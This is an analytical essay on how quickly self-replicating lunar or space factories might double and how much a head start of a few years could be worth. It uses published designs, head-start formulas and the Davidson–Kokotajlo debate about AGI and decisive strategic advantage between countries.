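The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years and gained no permanent advantage from it. A four-year lead could matter far more in an industry that builds copies of itself, because the leader would keep doubling its capacity while its rival was still working on its first replicator. The size of the advantage would depend on the doubling time. Published doubling times range from about three months to several years, but they come from paper designs and guesses because nobody has built a complete replicator.

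### Published doubling times

The best-known design, from a 1980 NASA summer study, is a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and turn lunar soil into more machines like its own (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*). It would make 100 tons of equipment in a working year, enough for one copy of itself. But the study's growth table counts two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the two-week lunar night. The doubling time is therefore two years.

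Growth is faster if all the existing factories work together on each new one. A thousand factories can finish the next one in a thousandth of a working year, and it starts contributing immediately. This shortens the doubling time to about 1.4 years. After 20 calendar years there would be 512 factories if each copied only itself, and about 12,400 if they cooperated.

The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a workshop's much faster plan, in which a 37-ton lunar plant would copy itself in 90 days using about four tons of specialized or labor-intensive parts from Earth. A six-ton machine shop would have to make 33 tons of products in three months, a rate the review calls well within normal industrial practice on Earth. But a shop that can make 33 tons of simple parts may still be unable to make another machine shop.

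*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with machines that could not copy themselves. They would build cruder machines from lunar materials, and each generation would then make a better one, with help from Earth. Landing 12 tons over about 20 years would leave 156 tons of working equipment, and landing 41 tons could leave as much as 40,000. If both programs took 20 years, the equipment would double about every five years on average in the smaller program and every two years in the larger. The true doubling times would be somewhat shorter, because part of the equipment arrives late. Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough.

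Forethought's estimate is for the whole economy rather than a lunar factory. It guesses that physical capital would take about a year to double after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can automate both mental and physical work. It suggests that doubling might take only weeks with the best possible technology.

| Source | System | Doubling time | Supplies from Earth |
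|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas and Gilbreath | 100-ton lunar factory | 1.4 to 2 years | Few or none |
| Space Studies Institute | 37-ton lunar plant | 90 days | About 4 tons per copy |
| Metzger and colleagues | 12 to 41 tons landed in stages | Roughly 2 to 5 years | Electronics at first, later nothing |
| Forethought | All physical capital after AGI | About 1 year | Not specific to space |

Much of the variation comes from closure, a system's ability to make everything its copies need. The NASA study found that a factory that extracted all 84 elements in common industrial use would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because many of them are extremely rare in lunar soil. A design that used only 18 elements would process 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery, compared with almost 3,000 for all 84. The study therefore predicted that importing the last 5 to 10 percent of what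 a copy needs, including microchips and ball bearings, would often be cheaper than making it on the Moon. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a lunar system that achieves full physical closure only with material from asteroids.

The doubling time also depends on how much of the output the owner reinvests. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) models the growth of an off-Earth industry from how fast its plant makes new plant, the share of that output the owner reinvests, and how fast old plant wears out. Suppose a plant makes its own mass every year and loses 10 percent to wear. If the owner reinvests everything, capacity grows at 90 percent a year and doubles in about nine months. If the owner sends half the output to customers, growth falls to 40 percent and doubling takes about 21 months.

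### What a head start is worth

Suppose two countries begin with equal seeds and both double their capacity every *D* years. A leader that starts *L* years early has doubled *L*/*D* times when its rival begins, so it has 2^(*L*/*D*) times the rival's capacity. The ratio stays constant while both grow at the same rate. The table applies this formula to a lead of 49 months, the length of the American atomic monopoly, and shows the lead a country would need for a larger share of the two countries' combined capacity.

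| Doubling time | Leader's share after a 49-month lead | Lead needed for 90% | Lead needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 64% | 16 years | 33 years |
| 2 years | 80% | 6.3 years | 13 years |
| 1 year | 94% | 3.2 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 months | More than 99.99% | 9.5 months | 20 months |

If both sides grow at the same rate, a leader needs a head start of about 3.2 doublings to hold 90 percent of total capacity, or nine times its rival's. Holding 99 percent takes about 6.6 doublings. At NASA's two-year doubling time, those head starts are about 6 and 13 years, both well beyond the roughly four-year US lead in atomic weapons.

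A rival that starts late can catch up by using a larger seed. A seed *k* times the size of the leader's makes up log₂ *k* doublings. To cancel a 49-month lead, the rival needs a seed 1.8 times as large if capacity doubles every five years, and 17 times as large if it doubles every year. For the NASA design, a seed 17 times as large means landing 1,700 tons instead of 100, which would be expensive, but a rich country might manage it. If capacity doubled every three months, the rival would need more than 80,000 seeds weighing over eight million tons in total, so only an earlier start would help.

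The rival can also grow faster. Suppose the leader in the wear example is four years ahead but sends half its output to customers, while its rival reinvests everything. The rival would overtake the leader in a little over three years. Later starters may also have better designs, as European gunmakers eventually did, although a leader can adopt an improved design too. The formula is therefore most useful when two countries have similar machines and both put growth first.

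### When the shares become permanent

A ratio of 17 to 1 can hold for several years and still not be permanent. If the leader and its rival had separate territories of equal size, the leader would fill its own first and stop growing, and the rival would catch up a few years later. The ratio becomes permanent only if both countries draw on the same limited resources, claim all of them and respect each other's claims.

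The NASA study estimates that about three billion seed factories would cover the Moon. One seed would need between 31 and 32 doublings to reach that number, which would take 63 years if the number doubled every two years and about eight years if it doubled every 90 days. After 50 years of doubling every two years, factories would cover only about 1 percent of the surface. A rival could start then with 99 percent of the land free, but the leader would already have more than 30 million factories that could expand onto it.

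Exponential growth could also stop before the land runs out. The study pointed out that factories packed side by side soon surround one another. Unless materials can move in and out of the interior, only the factories on the edge can expand, and the total then grows with the square of time. Under that kind of growth, the leader's percentage advantage shrinks. A country that started four years before its rival would have 56 percent more factories 20 years after it began, and 18 percent more after 50 years. Long supply routes between asteroids might have a similar effect, so the exponential formula gives an upper limit on the value of an early start.

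### Forethought's argument about copying

In the basic model in Tom Davidson's Forethought essay, AGI lets an economy turn its output into more workers, so growth speeds up with size rather than following a fixed doubling time, and the largest country pulls ahead. Trade weakens this result, since the countries left behind could trade with one another and grow as a bloc. To outgrow them, the leader or its alliance would need more than half of world output.

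Copying is a harder problem for the leader. Davidson argues that blocking it would take a large, well-coordinated effort, because a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales and accept a smaller economy today in return for a larger share later. Most of the world's factories and workers would also be outside the leading country, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by showing, say, German manufacturers how to build advanced robots. If they did, the first self-replicating robots would already be spread across several countries.

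He can imagine two groups making the effort anyway: an alliance that extended today's export controls on AI chips, or a small faction that had seized power. The record gives some support to the first possibility, since the ban on selling EUV machines to China has held since 2019. But that ban had to stop only one company from selling one product, and Venice failed even to keep its glassmakers at home. A ban on copying replicators might have to cover robots, mining equipment, chemical plants and the AI that runs them.

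Davidson leaves open whether the race for space resources would be winner-takes-all. Countries might claim resources in proportion to their economies, so a country with 60 percent of world output would get 60 percent of the solar system's resources. Expansion into space could then make that country's share permanent without increasing it. A country that held 90 percent of world output for only a few years could lock in 90 percent of the resources before others caught up.

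A leader whose seed is one and a half times the size of everyone else's combined has a 60 percent share. To reach 90 percent, it would need another sixfold advantage, or about 2.6 doublings. The head-start formula puts that at about five years if capacity doubles every two years, and about eight months if it doubles every three months. A winner-takes-all outcome is therefore quite plausible with fast replicators and much less plausible with slow ones.

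### Does copying speed up too?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had already argued that a short lead could be decisive. He assumed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that if a country 30 years ahead could have conquered the world in the industrial era, a lead of four months to three years could be enough in the faster one. He put the chance that a single AI project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more.

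His argument depends on leaks and spying staying about as fast as they are now. People would still have to recruit spies, steal plans and learn how to use them, while the leader's research advanced much faster. The Soviet bomb was his example of how long copying can take even with good spies. Britain had failed to keep its industrial machines secret, but he thought a single AI project would leak much less than an entire economy. The atomic record supports his argument, since Ord's shortest estimate for the leak of a key idea was two months. At 100 times the normal pace, a leader would do almost 17 years' worth of research in that time.

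Kokotajlo later withdrew an important step of his argument, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 30 a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rival can find those 90 ideas in less than four months. A leader can keep its lead in time if it makes all its own discoveries, but if it gets most of its ideas from public research, it speeds up only because everyone else does.

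He compared this to two cars joining a highway, one three seconds behind the other. If each accelerates under its own power, they stay three seconds apart while the distance between them grows. If a strong wind pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks. He still thought 30 years had been enough in the industrial era and that leads of a few months to three years were common. But he no longer had a good reason to expect a leader to keep its lead, unless a large part of the important research (he suggested 30 percent) happened inside one company.

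In 2025 Kokotajlo raised the speed of spying again, this time as an objection to Davidson's essay. He argued that German engineers who took apart an advanced American machine would still work at human speed, so their copy would be obsolete before they finished it. Davidson replied that the Germans would have AI too, and asked why AI should speed up invention more than copying. They were imagining different rivals. Kokotajlo's would have no comparable AI for months or years, while Davidson's could buy or build something nearly as good.

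For a replicator, their disagreement is essentially about the ratio of lead to doubling time, *L*/*D*. The next table starts with the 49-month lead and a five-year doubling time, then shows cases where copying, construction or both are ten times faster.

| What becomes ten times faster | Lead | Doubling time | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 months | 5 years | 64% |
| Construction | 49 months | 6 months | 99.7% |
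| Copying | 5 months | 5 years | 51% |
| Both | 5 months | 6 months | 64% |

If AI speeds up copying and construction equally, the result doesn't change. Kokotajlo's position corresponds to the second row and Davidson's roughly to the fourth. The third row is also possible, because AI might solve the design problems quickly while mining and smelting stay slow.

A rival could also steal the AI itself. In an interview with the career advice group 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said it was "quite plausible" that China would steal an advanced American model. A stolen model could let a rival's engineers work at close to the leader's speed, though they would still need enough chips to run it. This weakens his case for slow copying, since one theft could help a rival as much as many ordinary leaks.

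### How much secrecy adds

*Agreements Have a Clock* offers a way to estimate the value of better security. In its main example, the follower is six months behind when the leader stops making progress, but needs 12 months to catch up because it has less to learn as the gap closes. Something similar could happen with replicators if the leader settled on a working design and started copying it while its rival was still developing one.

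Halving the flow of knowledge to the follower adds about three months to the leader's head start, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds only about a month and a half. The three extra months raise the leader's share from 67 to 70 percent if replicators double every year, and from 94 to 97 percent if they double every three months. In the second case, the follower's share falls by almost half.

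These numbers illustrate the method and are not forecasts. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The model concerns progress in AI, where a follower doesn't have to dig mines or launch rockets. A replicator model would need its own estimates of how much a rival could learn from the leader and how much it would have to work out alone.

### Would rivals let a gap open?

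Some participants in online discussions of space industry doubt that a long lead would ever arise. They accept that a one-year head start could be decisive, but argue that everyone would know this in advance, so no country with the necessary technology would stand by for a year while another kept doubling its industry.

This is a good argument about countries that are able to start and are only deciding when, but it doesn't apply to countries that lack the technology. Most of the longest modern leads were over countries that lacked it. Governments can also react more slowly than the argument requires, as the German navy did with the new type of battleship. A replicator might be even easier to ignore at first. After ten years of doubling every two years, a 100-ton seed would have grown to only 3,200 tons of equipment, which a skeptical government could dismiss as an expensive research station.

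A leader could probably disguise the purpose of its equipment more easily than it could hide the equipment itself. One suggestion is that a company could pass off the early stages as ordinary asteroid mining. Such a disguise might gain it a year or two, but rivals would be unlikely to miss a decade of growth. Developing the machines might also take a bigger effort than the Apollo Moon program, which would be very hard to hide.

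Rivals could also counter the leader without a replicator of their own, by refusing to sell it parts or launches, threatening it on Earth, or attacking the seed while it was still small. Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis. These countermeasures would probably work best in the first few doublings, before the leader had factories in many places, but the danger would also be least obvious then.

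### Silkworm or lithography machine?

No past machine could copy itself, so any comparison between replicators and historical cases is an inference. The closest match for a complete replicator is the silkworm, which produces silk and breeds more silkworms. A country that captured one complete replicator would likewise have both the product and the means of making more.

A rival that captured a self-replicating factory might even get the instructions for building more. The mathematician John von Neumann, whose work Freitas and Gilbreath review, imagined a machine that builds a duplicate from spare parts and then copies its own memory tape into it, so every machine in the line carries the complete plan. A leader could instead keep the plan on Earth and direct the factories by radio, which the NASA study also considered. A captured factory would then be much less useful, like the Greek fire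 siphons that the Bulgarians captured.

The comparison with silk has limits. Travelers could buy or smuggle silkworm eggs, but a rival would have to reach a factory on the Moon or an asteroid and take it from its owner. The leader could also lock the factory's software, a protection that silkworm eggs lacked. The rival would then need a way to land and power its copy, just as silk growers needed mulberry leaves.

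A replicator that depends on imported parts is more like an EUV machine, which no rival has copied, partly because ASML's suppliers are so hard to replace. The parts most likely to come from Earth are computer chips, which EUV machines help make. Metzger and colleagues expect a growing lunar industry to need so many chips within a few decades that launching them would cost too much. Their plan therefore calls for robots to build lithography machines on the Moon, where one laboratory could make chips for every other site. They thought robots could do this after another couple of decades of progress. China's experience with lithography since then suggests that it could take longer, though the lunar builders would have the original designs and could settle for older, simpler chips.

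Imported parts also limit growth. The Space Studies Institute's plant needs four tons from Earth for each copy, but after 20 doublings the total would exceed four million tons. Long before that, the lunar industry could double only as fast as Earth's factories and rockets increased their deliveries. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) proposes a system that makes almost all of its own parts under human guidance, and suggests that such a system could grow into a large colony within two decades if it doubled in less than a year. How long it could sustain that rate would depend on the supply of the remaining parts, and whoever controlled that supply could stop it.

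The atomic bomb, an intermediate case, is probably the best match. A rival may know that a replicator works and be able to make every part of it, yet still need several years to design the seed, build it and get it to the Moon. That would take a very large industrial effort, but the rival would not depend on a supplier that refused to sell.

### Ranges for the lead

The three comparisons suggest different ranges for the lead, measured from the leader's first working replicator to a rival's. All three assume that the rival starts at once and works about as fast as past programs did. The shares assume that both sides have equal seeds and equal doubling times.

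| Condition | Likely lead | Leader's share if capacity doubles every 5 years | Every 2 years | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival obtains a complete replicator and its instructions | 6 months to 3 years | 52–60% | 54–74% | 59–89% |
| Rival has to build its own seed but can make or buy every part | 3 to 6 years | 60–70% | 74–89% | 89–98% |
| Rival has to recreate suppliers that only the leader can use | 8 to 20 years or more | 75–94% | 94–99.9% | More than 99% |

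The first range comes from Byzantine silk, French mirrors and Viennese porcelain, where copying took one to three years after a ruler or official decided to get the technology. Its lower end assumes that the rival already has suitable rockets and landers. The second range comes from the Dreadnought and the Soviet and British atomic bombs. The third comes from stealth aircraft and EUV, and is the least certain because China is still working on its EUV machine. Each range is based on too few cases to give it a probability.

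If a rival did not start trying to copy the technology at once, its delay would add to any of these leads, and that delay has no obvious upper limit. Faster AI could shorten all three ranges, but if it shortened the doubling time by the same proportion, the leader's share would stay the same.

The bottom right of the table is less likely than it looks. A leader whose replicators depended on rare suppliers might have a lead of 20 years, but its industry could not double every year for long unless the suppliers' output did too. Complete replicators could keep doubling, but a rival that got hold of one could copy it quickly. The most dangerous case is a complete replicator that no rival can capture, and the first of which only the leader's suppliers could have produced. The leader could then have both a long lead and a short doubling time, and even ten years would be enough for it to take nearly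 everything.
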